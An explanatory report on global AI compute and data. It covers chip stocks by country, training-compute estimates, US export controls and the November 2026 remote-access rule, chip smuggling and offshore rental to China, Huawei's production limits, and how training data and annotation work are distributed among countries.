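The United States has most of the world's AI chips, and China has about a tenth. Nobody seems to have published a count for most other large non-OECD countries. American export controls limit China's computing power, although Chinese companies have made up part of the shortfall with smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad.

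### Chips and data centres by country

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate where AI chips have gone. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes itself. The rest of the world, including Europe and Japan, has the remaining 18%.

The table gives chips in H100-equivalents unless it names another type. Licences and plans are in a separate column because companies often build announced data centres late or smaller than planned.

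| Country | Chips in place | Power | Licensed or planned | Main owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 million (end of 2025); perhaps 35 million (November 2026) | 56 GW for all data centres (forecast for end of 2026) | – | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle |
| China | 2.8 million (April 2026); perhaps 6 million (November 2026); both include chips rented abroad | 170 MW at Huawei's Horinger site (November 2026) | 351 MW at Horinger (early 2028) | Huawei, large internet companies, foreign landlords |
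| India | 38,000 chips in the government scheme (November 2025); over 20,000 Blackwell Ultra chips at Yotta (February 2026) | No public total | 70 MW at two sites (February 2026) | Indian cloud companies |
| Russia | No public count | No public total | Money for perhaps 40,000 to 95,000 | Sber, Yandex and others |
| UAE | 7,000 held by Microsoft (November 2025) | No public total | About 107,000 under licence (November 2025); 5 GW campus (May 2025) | G42, Microsoft |
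| Saudi Arabia | No public count | No public total | About 88,000 under licence and a 500 MW site (November 2025) | HUMAIN |
| Brazil | No public count | No public total | – | No public breakdown |
| Indonesia | No public count | No public total | – | Oracle, at one large site |

The American figures are rough. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's holdings at around 5 million, about a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million at the end of 2025. The American share of that is 14 million. Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and the same growth would bring the American stock to about 35 million by November 2026. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that the largest American technology companies are spending some $670 billion on computing clusters this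 year.

For China, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. One writer added up the chips from every source, another worked backwards from the computing power needed to train and run China's models, and their results were nearly the same.

The November figure comes from ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, which estimates that chips rented abroad make up a fifth of China's supply. If the rented pool is about 1.2 million, the total is about 6 million. Applying Epoch AI's 10% share to a world stock that has grown 2.6-fold, then adding the rented chips, gives a similar total. But ChinaTalk changed its model between April and November, so China's supply may not have doubled in those seven months. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound because the country's computing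 infrastructure is opaque.

Counting operations per second also undervalues some of China's stock. Before April 2025, Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to stay under American limits. These chips count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but the H20 has so much fast memory that it is arguably better than the H100 at running finished models.

China's largest sites are small by American standards. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100 chips. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre, which implies that Colossus 2 has the equivalent of about 1.2 million. A lack of electricity is not holding China back. Anthropic's head of national security told the Senate in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra,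 2025) that China had added more than 400 GW of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States.

The figure for Yotta, an Indian cloud company, comes from its supplier, NVIDIA. Puri, in *India Fuels Its AI Mission With NVIDIA*, describes a service "powered by" more than 20,000 Blackwell Ultra chips, but that wording doesn't establish how many were running in February. At about 2.5 H100s each, they would provide about 50,000 H100-equivalents. Even if none of these chips are among the government's 38,000, the two pools together would be only slightly larger than Horinger.

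Russia's figure is a guess based on its developers' hardware budget of $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion. Figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) put the cost of servers in the largest known case of smuggling to China at about $18,000 per H100-equivalent. Resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times as high, and at those prices the whole Russian budget would buy 40,000 to 95,000 H100-equivalents.

### From chips to training runs

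A simple formula shows what a stock of chips can train:

C = N × P × U × T

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, and P is each chip's peak speed in operations per second. U is utilisation, the share of peak speed the chips reach in practice, and T is the time in seconds. Utilisation is well below 100% because chips wait for data and for one another, and because hardware fails during long runs.

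An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common number format for training. Sarvam, the Indian start-up, had 4,096 of them. At 40% utilisation they deliver

4,096 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP a day.

| Training compute | Time on 4,096 H100s | Model trained at about this scale |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | One week | Sarvam 105B |
| 4 × 10^24 | Four weeks | Falcon 180B (UAE, 2023) |
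| 10^25 | Ten weeks | – |
| 10^26 | Two years | – |
| 5 × 10^26 | Ten years | Grok 4 |

A cluster of this size can therefore train a model with 10^25 FLOP, but it is close to useless for 10^26 because the model would be badly out of date before training finished. Frontier developers reach their larger totals by using more chips rather than training for longer. Finishing a run on the scale of Grok 4's in 100 days takes about 146,000 H100s at the same utilisation.

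If training compute has kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4 came out in 2025, a frontier training run in mid-2026 used around 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Sarvam's cluster would need almost 50 years to complete such a run.

By the same formula, Horinger could match Grok 4's run in about six months, and Colossus 2 could do so in under two weeks. This comparison is generous to Huawei because it assumes that Huawei's chips reach the same utilisation as Nvidia's. It also assumes that the whole site works on a single run. Developers also need chips for experiments and for serving users, so a country with only enough chips for one large run will probably not do that run very well.

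The United States and China account for nearly all of the total estimated training compute of the models in Epoch AI's database, according to Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*.

### Chips on a country's soil and chips it controls

Most counts of computing power go by where the chips are, which can be misleading about who gets to use them. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, separate the parts of the AI industry that a country's companies run from the parts located on its territory. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the supply chain, but only one of them is in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four positions, and Vietnamese companies hold one. Liu and Turobov add that neither running a part of the industry nor hosting it is enough alone to give a country's government control.

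The Gulf states are the most important case. In May 2025 the Emirati company G42 and American partners announced a 5 GW data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. One gigawatt is for Stargate UAE, which G42 is building and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate, with the first 200 MW due in 2026. In November 2025 Microsoft reported that it had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, in the UAE (about 7,000 H100-equivalents) and licences for 60,400 more (about 19,000 H100-equivalents).

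The same month, the US Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, equivalent to about 88,000 H100s, to each of G42 and Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN. HUMAIN also announced a 500 MW data centre with xAI, the maker of Grok.

Even if all of this is built, OpenAI would decide what runs on the servers it operates, and a laboratory in Abu Dhabi could use only what the operators agreed to rent to it. Counting chips by location would therefore overstate the UAE's AI power. The Emirati government could cut the power or seize the buildings, but it would then have chips without the supplier's support and could expect no more licences. Each side could stop the other from using the site, which is a weaker form of control than being able to train a model on it.

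The chips G42 itself owns matter more for Emirati models. K2 Horizon, the country's flagship, took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and 35,000 GB300s could do that much computation in less than a day. If G42 received its full allotment and let the university institute behind K2 use a tenth of it, chips would no longer be the main limit on the size of Emirati models.

Malaysia, by contrast, provides the land and electricity for data centres where Chinese companies do most of the computing. According to ChinaTalk, three data centres in the state of Johor have about 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. The companies DayOne and Bridge run the three centres.

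Plans for data centres in the Gulf may also slip for reasons unrelated to chips. In April 2026, during the war in Iran, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow construction and disrupt Gulf investment, though it probably wouldn't derail the worldwide expansion.

### American chip controls in December 2026

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, stopped sales to China of Nvidia's A100 and similar chips by limiting both chip speed and the bandwidth of the links between chips. Nvidia then sold China the A800 and H800, which were about as fast but had slower links, until BIS restricted those too in October 2023. Nvidia next sold the H20, and BIS began requiring a licence for it in April 2025. In all, Chinese customers legally bought foreign chips with the combined computing power of about 460,000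 Nvidia H100s.

The table gives the main rules now in force.

| Country | Buying advanced American chips | Renting them in third countries |
|---|---|---|
| China | Blackwell chips barred; the older H200 only under licence | Licence for more than about 760 H100s |
| Russia and Iran | Barred | Licence for more than about 760 H100s |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Under licence | No such limit |
| India | Generally no licence | No such limit |
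| Brazil and Indonesia | Under licence since November 2026, except for American-owned buyers | No such limit |

In April, ChinaTalk described Chinese orders for the H200 as stuck in regulatory limbo, so permission to sell the chips may not have led to many deliveries. The UAE and Saudi Arabia came under the controls in 2023, as Lennart Heim explains in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. India is in none of the country groups for which chip exports need a licence. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing worldwide, but the Trump administration never enforced it.

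BIS formally withdrew most of that rule on 19 November 2026, when it published a new one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the changes. The most important change affects data centres outside the United States that rent computing power to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. Such rental was generally legal before. Now a supplier needs a licence to ship chips to a data centre if it knows that the site will provide such companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with.

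That limit is equal to about 760 H100s, which at 40% utilisation would take over five weeks to perform 10^24 FLOP and more than a year to perform 10^25. Without a licence, a Chinese company could therefore still rent enough computing power to fine-tune a model, but not to pre-train a competitive one. BIS adds together sites that share work, so a tenant can't avoid the limit by spreading a job over several linked data centres.

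Under the rule, a data centre also needs permission to start renting above the limit to Chinese companies, even if it bought its chips years ago, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres already doing so have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

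Another part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to China. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt as long as the exporter reports the shipments. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in São Paulo without a licence, while a Brazilian company has to apply for one. This will tend to increase American companies' share of the chips in Brazil and Indonesia.

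BIS also made it harder for Chinese chip designers to have their products made abroad. TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea have paused some shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and Xiaomi, according to a Financial Times report that ChinaTalk cites.

The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, and it exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose the next video in an app. The exemption could be a large gap. DayOne, which runs the two biggest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes to be ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which of ByteDance's rented chips recommend videos and which train models. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* also reports that analysts found several drafting errors in the rule.

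The bigger doubt is whether the rule will be enforced. BIS will decide applications case by case and has not stated its criteria. ChinaTalk also questions whether the Commerce Department wants to enforce a rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote for it, especially since President Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang.

### Smuggling and offshore rental

ChinaTalk's count from April 2026 shows how much of China's computing power came from outside the legal chip trade.

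| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal foreign purchases | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |

Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling is higher, at 660,000 by the end of 2025, or about a third of all the computing power in China. Epoch AI assumes that more of the smuggled chips were recent, powerful ones. Its estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's stock.

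Public allegations of smuggling cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for about nine-tenths of that total. In the first, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, which Epoch AI counts as about 141,000 H100-equivalents. In the second, the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, seem to hold about 50,000 fewer chips than it imported. The Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed a criminal investigation. Neither case has produced proof that all the chips reached China. But if journalists and prosecutors had missed these two cases, the public record would suggest a trade about a tenth as large, which is a good reason to think that other cases remain undiscovered.

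Trade statistics also point to large-scale smuggling. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. This is weaker evidence than an indictment, because countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but the gap is very large.

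Rental has become more important than smuggling for the newest models. ChinaTalk estimates that rented clusters provide a third of the computing power China can use for frontier training, because they are much larger than most clusters of Chinese chips. Sites in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected the rented share of all Chinese computing power to rise from 24% at the end of 2026 to 31% a year later, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*.

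The delay in sending signals over long distances does not seem to prevent Chinese laboratories from using rented chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk cited it in April as a reason to doubt that they could. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with others at the same site, so their distance from the engineers in Beijing matters little. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had built their latest models on Blackwell chips. They could have got these only by renting or smuggling.

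Chinese companies wanted much more computing power. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. These chips would provide about as much computing power as the whole rented pool, but BIS returned the applications without a decision. In early November, after American officials raised concerns, Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent. In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, Garcia Herrero (2026) notes that Chinese companies dominate the region's rental market, so the companies that own the data centres will suffer too.

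### Have the controls delayed Chinese models?

The best evidence comes from engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, who said that research and model releases had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly because of computing shortages, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. DeepSeek restricted its chatbot in mid-November to free up chips for training. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers soon after it released Kimi K3, and apologised in October for limiting use of that model's successor.

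The rationing is weaker evidence than the engineers' accounts, because a popular product can overwhelm its servers even without export controls. All of these shortages began before the November rule could have had much effect. They reflect the older controls and a lack of money. The expected delays to GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 are the first that insiders have linked to the new limits, but neither model's original timetable was certain.

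ChinaTalk estimates that for every 10% of China's rented computing power the new rule removes, China would be a little over a month further behind in reaching a given level of frontier computing power by the end of 2028. The rule would have to remove roughly half of the rented computing power to cause the six-month delay in the article's title. A rule with no leaks or exemptions would delay China by almost a year.

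These delays are in computing power, and the resulting delays in model capability should be shorter. India's capability lag is about half its lag in training compute. If something similar held for China, a six-month delay in computing power would lengthen its capability lag by about three months. The comparison is rough because China is much closer to the frontier and has fewer ready-made methods to copy.

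### Huawei and the argument that controls backfire

Huawei makes China's most powerful AI chips but can't make many. It planned to produce around 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026. That chip is weaker than Nvidia's H100 from 2022, according to Feith's analysis published by the Hudson Institute, so Huawei's planned output for the year would be less than 750,000 H100-equivalents. In the third quarter alone, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the chips Google designs for itself.

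Estimates of Huawei's gap with Nvidia are similar in scale. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites 4% for 2026 and 2% for 2027. Its figures are no more pessimistic about Huawei than Epoch AI's, although Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for tighter controls.

Memory is the main bottleneck. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is hard to make, and American controls restrict China's access to both the memory and the tools to make it. Chinese memory output is growing fast, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but by then Nvidia would get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output would be about 1% of Nvidia's.

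Some advocates of controls overstate how far Huawei lags Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* claims that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei at less than half of Nvidia's output. By Epoch AI's figures, a thirtyfold increase should be enough to reach half, even if Nvidia's own output grew 2.5-fold in the meantime, though nobody expects Huawei to grow thirtyfold in a year. The Council's article also estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029, which is a better measure of what the controls withhold.

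Critics of the controls, including Huang, argue that China should stay dependent on American technology, and that cutting it off gives Chinese companies a reason to build their own. Rui Ma of the research firm Tech Buzz China thinks tighter controls could speed this up, though she doesn't expect quick results. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train them. DeepSeek is training its next flagship, V5, on Huawei's chips, according to people familiar with the work.

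Meituan, the food-delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. If those chips matched Huawei's 910C, the cluster would have about as much computing power as 38,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, it could deliver 10^26 FLOP in eleven weeks. Real utilisation is probably lower. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips when they can get them.

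It is hard to know how much of this progress the controls caused. China launched its main programmes for a domestic chip industry years before the 2022 controls. When the United States allowed H20 sales again in 2025, the Chinese government restricted imports of the chip. It evidently wants domestic chips whether or not American ones are on sale. Chan also describes an aggressive push for self-sufficiency in chips in testimony to Congress.

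The controls also help Huawei by keeping Nvidia out of China. Huawei gains customers who would otherwise have bought elsewhere, and those customers help it find and fix faults in its software. But the controls keep out advanced manufacturing tools and memory too, which limits how many chips Huawei can produce for them. For the next two years or so, the limit on production matters more than the added customers, and the controls clearly reduce China's computing power. Over ten years, the critics could turn out to be right, particularly if China learns to make the tools.

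### Why cheap electricity rarely wins

Countries with plenty of cheap electricity might hope to gain a place in AI by selling computing services. In the World Bank working paper *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, Lokshin (2026) tests this idea with a trade model of 85 countries. In the model, each country produces computing power from chips, buildings and electricity. Buyers choose the cheapest supplier after adding a cost for the delay in sending data over long distances and a "sovereignty premium", the extra cost of relying on a country they don't fully trust.

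Chips account for about 90% of the cost of computing and cost about the same everywhere, so production costs differ by only 12–20% between countries. Modest problems with trust, regulation or finance can cancel the advantage of cheap power. If a local company pays ten percentage points more for its capital than a large American one, each hour on a chip costs $0.29 more, which is about four times the whole difference in electricity costs among the 20 cheapest producers.

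Actual investment fits this account. Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer in the model but has only 5 MW of data centres. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most foreign investment among developing countries, though their costs are in the middle of the ranking. Unlike the financing result, this result depends on how large a premium Lokshin assumes buyers in rich countries would demand, which nobody can observe directly.

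The model also helps explain why the Gulf states have done better than other energy exporters. Besides having cheap power, they can finance data centres with their own money, and their American partners bring customers who trust them.

Russia has cheap energy too, but it can't buy chips at the world price. If smuggled chips cost one and a half times as much as legal ones, and chips are normally 90% of the cost of computing, then computing costs about 45% more in Russia than it would with legal chips. Even free electricity would offset only a small part of that increase.

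## What training data do these countries hold, and does it help them?

Countries behind the frontier hold plenty of data, but most of it does little to improve a model's general capabilities. For pre-training, leaders and followers use much the same public text. Government and company records, such as payments or camera footage, mainly improve specialised systems. Post-training needs data that people create for it, such as work tasks with a way to grade the results. Such data could shorten a lag, and Chinese laboratories already buy it from American companies.

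### Public text

Much pre-training text comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of more than 300 billion web pages run by a non-profit. It probably contains more than 100 trillion tokens (*Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, 2026), about six times what Sarvam planned to use for its largest model. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 and the UAE's Falcon were both trained on filtered versions of it.

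A language's share of the web depends on what one counts. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) counts websites, while OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, counts pages.

| Language | Websites (August 2026) | All web pages | Pages on the million most visited sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.5% | 20.1% | 21.8% |
| Portuguese | 4.1% | 3.2% | 3.9% |
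| Russian | 3.4% | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| Chinese | 1.3% | 19.0% | 2.8% |
| Indonesian | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Arabic | 0.6% | 3.7% | 1.6% |
| Hindi | 0.07% (older count) | 3.8% | 0.8% |

Digitalrosh's *What Languages Dominate the Internet?* gives the older Hindi figure, also from W3Techs. The newer list does not include Hindi, Hausa, Yoruba or Amharic.

Qian's figure for Chinese, 1.1%, was W3Techs' count a year earlier. It probably understates how much Chinese text is available for training. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora* found that 5% of pages in a sample of Common Crawl were mainly in Chinese and 45% in English.

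Either way, the share is weak evidence of who has an advantage, because laboratories in Beijing and San Francisco can download the same archive. The main exception is text on Chinese platforms such as WeChat and Rednote, which block outside crawlers. The platforms' owners have this text, but neither American laboratories nor rival Chinese ones can easily get it. Qian notes that Chinese companies have little incentive to exchange data with one another.

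### Languages with little text

Scarce text in a language makes a model worse and more expensive to use in that language. *TokEval* (2026) describes a training mixture of five million documents in which languages other than English are weighted by how much text they have on the web. The mixture contains 531,000 documents in Russian and only 1,800 in Tamil, which has about 80 million speakers.

The extra cost comes from the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens before a model reads it. A tokenizer built on English text has few pieces that fit Tamil, so it cuts Tamil words into many fragments. Developers and users pay for computing by the token, so they get less Tamil text for the same money. The fragmentation can also mean that a model trains on even less of the scarce Tamil text. In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), with an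 English-only tokenizer, Tamil's share of the text the model trained on was 41% lower than its share of the text selected for training. A tokenizer built on many languages avoids most of this problem, but it cannot supply missing text.

Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* lists 122 languages that each make up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl's pages. The analysis was automatically generated, and its population figures are rough. Gujarati has about 65 million native speakers and makes up 0.0127% of the pages. If Gujarati pages are of average length, the whole archive contains about 13 billion Gujarati tokens, many of them repeats. By a common rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of about 0.65 billion parameters, slightly larger than South Africa's InkubaLM.

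Developers don't need to train a Gujarati model on Gujarati alone, because models carry much of what they learn in English over to other languages. This is why Brazilian and Nigerian developers could start from Meta's Llama. An American model scored highest in the Jais team's comparison on Arabic exam questions, although Arabic makes up only 0.6% of websites. For a language with that small a share of the web, scarce text seems to hold back the leaders less than a lack of computing power and expertise holds back the followers.

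Governments can still do a lot to improve models in smaller languages. India's translation service Bhashini, launched in 2022, is built into public services people already use. A pensioner in Odisha can file a complaint in Odia without filling in Hindi forms, and pilgrims at the Maha Kumbh Mela festival used its chatbot, available in 11 languages, to find lost relatives, according to The National.

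Bhashini handles 300 million translations a month. If each ran to 50 tokens, that would be about 180 billion tokens a year, or some 5 billion for each of its 35 languages. Five billion tokens would add a lot to the Gujarati text on the web. But about half of the text would be Bhashini's own output, and much of the rest would be short and repetitive. The total for all 35 languages would be about 1% of the text Sarvam planned to use.

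The IndiaAI Mission also runs AIKosh, a public library of datasets and models that opened in March 2025. It can save start-ups from each having to find and clean the same material. How useful it is for languages such as Odia will depend on how much new speech and text Indian institutions record or digitise for it. Common Crawl acknowledges that its archive has always been biased towards English, and is asking speakers of smaller languages to help widen its coverage.

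### Government and company records

China's government treats data as a strategic asset, and many people in Washington believe China's surveillance system and huge population will give its AI a lasting advantage. India has an even larger population and might hope for a similar advantage.

Such records improve the systems that use them. Camera footage helps a program recognise faces, payment records help a bank spot fraud, and viewing histories help TikTok choose the next video. But a billion payment records mostly contain the same few kinds of fact (who paid whom, when and how much). They include no worked examples of proving a theorem or fixing code, so a language model would learn little from them that it could use for other tasks.

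The ranking of companies is fairly good evidence that platform data does little for general ability. DeepSeek and Moonshot began with no large platform, yet they have produced some of China's strongest models. If platform data helped much, Tencent, which owns WeChat, should be well ahead of both. Meta has billions of users, yet its place among the five frontier developers is the least certain.

Some company records are much more useful because they show people doing skilled work. Kourabi and Patel (2026) say in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that demand for private software code is very high, and they think buyers are acquiring failed start-ups just to get it. They also point out that Google can see how hundreds of millions of people use its spreadsheets and documents. Alibaba and ByteDance run popular office software in China, so they may have a similar advantage, though a smaller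 one outside Chinese-speaking workplaces.

Data from people using AI software goes to whoever runs the software, wherever the users live. When an Indian lawyer corrects ChatGPT's draft of a contract, OpenAI gets the correction. India's population would help Indian laboratories directly only if many Indians used Indian models.

Robotics is the most plausible exception, because the web has little data on how to move a hand. Even there, Chinese companies collect the data deliberately. At a centre in Shanghai, workers with headsets and joysticks guide AgiBot's humanoid robots through thousands of repetitions of tasks such as pouring water, according to Xinhua's *AI drives new career frontiers in China* (2026). AgiBot has collected over a million data points this way. This data could give China a lead in robotics without making its language models better at programming.

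Data-localisation rules, which require companies to keep certain data inside the country, give governments some bargaining power. India's central bank has required local storage of payment data since 2018. In 2021 it barred Mastercard from taking on new Indian customers for breaking the rule, and it lifted the ban in 2022 after the company complied. Indonesia has used its control over data transfers in trade talks, agreeing in July 2025 to let companies move personal data to the United States as part of a deal that lowered a threatened American tariff from 32% to 19%.

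Such rules give governments much less power over AI training. Governments cannot use them to recall public text that developers have already copied, and a storage rule does not by itself stop an American company from training a model in Mumbai and moving the weights to the United States. India can put pressure on the company mainly by threatening its access to Indian customers.

### Post-training data

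Post-training often uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and an algorithm strengthens the behavior that earned good grades. The tasks are set in environments, which are simulated workplaces with built-in grading. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of a copy of PowerPoint with a scoring guide written by consultants and designers. For programming, developers take real software with a known bug and check whether the model's fix passes the tests.

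Most of this material has to be made from scratch, unlike web text, though public code is a partial exception. The SWE-rebench project started with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub and produced 21,336 usable tasks, according to Kourabi and Patel. DeepSeek used 24,667 GitHub tasks to train V3.2. For V4, it trained separate expert models in fields such as mathematics, coding and agent work, then combined them into one (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

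SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power will rise from about 5% in early 2024 to a projected 55% in late 2026, Qian reports, while pre-training's share falls from 67% to 7%. The amount of computing power used for pre-training may still have grown. If the two companies' total computing power grew 2.6-fold a year, like the world's stock of AI chips, then by late 2026 they would be using about 45% more for pre-training than in early 2024 and about 150 times as much for post-training.

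An outside firm estimated these figures, which the companies don't publish. Better-documented cases show smaller shares. In a model-building project described in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), reinforcement learning used 17% of the computing power. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% to 28% as small models grew from 50 million to 680 million parameters. All the evidence suggests that the share is growing, but 55% may be too high.

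Chinese laboratories had made less of this shift by January 2026. Kourabi and Patel of SemiAnalysis estimated that month that Alibaba spent about 5% as much on post-training its Qwen models as on pre-training them. A low share doesn't prove that a model is weak, since they give a similar figure for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a frontier model in its day.

### Buying and making expert data

Each leading American laboratory spends roughly $1 billion a year on this kind of data, according to *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025). The six largest Chinese laboratories together spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to a Forbes investigation summarised in Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*. These companies include Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing, and no serious export restriction stops them from selling to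 Chinese laboratories.

The $500 million figure is weakly supported. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, two data entrepreneurs gave it to Forbes, based on estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that it also covers more than training environments. AfterQuery earns about $50 million a year from Chinese customers. Mercor gets 2% of its revenue from China, or around $20 million a year if its total is still about $1 billion. For the total to reach $500 million, other sellers would have to account for the remaining $430 million.

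The purchases seem to have worked. Kourabi and Patel believe that such environments played a huge part in improving Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. Chinese laboratories reportedly ask for the same products that OpenAI and Anthropic bought, because the American companies have already found the faulty ones. Avoiding those saves computing power as well as money, according to ChinaTalk. American laboratories can pay four or five times as much for exclusive rights, but the seller still learns from the job and can avoid the same mistakes when building a similar product for a Chinese client.

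The founders of two competitors, Micro1 and Scale AI, have criticised Mercor for selling to Chinese clients, and Mercor's chief executive denies helping anyone copy American models, according to Куликова in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. Mercor still plans to open an Asian office in 2027, partly to win more Chinese customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

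Theft is another way to get this data. In March 2026, hackers claimed to have taken four terabytes of data from Mercor and reportedly offered it for $1 million. Mercor pays its contractors more than that every day, according to Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*. It is unclear how much usable training data the hackers got.

China is also building its own supply of training data. Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) describes Alibaba's Siriser and ByteDance's Xpert, which pay architects, teachers and engineers to show a model how they work. A task can take several hours and usually pays 100 to 500 yuan ($14 to $70). Xpert says it has recruited more than 50,000 experts, and in June 2026 China's National Data Administration called for more experts to take part. Qian thinks the Chinese industry is at a very early stage, but low pay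 and official support could help it grow quickly.

### Annotation work for the leaders

Workers in Kenya, India and other poorer countries have labelled data for foreign AI companies for years. *The Hidden Kenyan Workers Training China's AI Models* (Dosunmu and Waithira, 2025) describes a man in Nairobi working at three in the morning, deciding whether video clips are in slow motion. American companies that sell training environments also hire overseas developers to build copies of popular websites, and these copies often sell for about $20,000 each.

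The workers' countries rarely keep any of the labelled data. The customer owns it, and each worker sees only a small piece. Siriser's contract even lets Alibaba and its partners train on a contributor's work and sell it to others without further consent or payment. Similarly, within China, labelling goes to inland provinces while the models and profits stay in the big coastal cities, according to the University of Washington's *The Invisible Labor of AI* (2026).

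Simple labelling is also becoming a smaller part of the business. TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* describes a move from low-paid contractors in poor countries to highly paid professionals, many of them in the United States. Kenya could therefore lose some of this work without having gained a model from it.

Workers' skills do stay in the country. An engineer in Bengaluru who has built coding environments for an American company could build them for Sarvam, if the contract allows it and Sarvam can pay.

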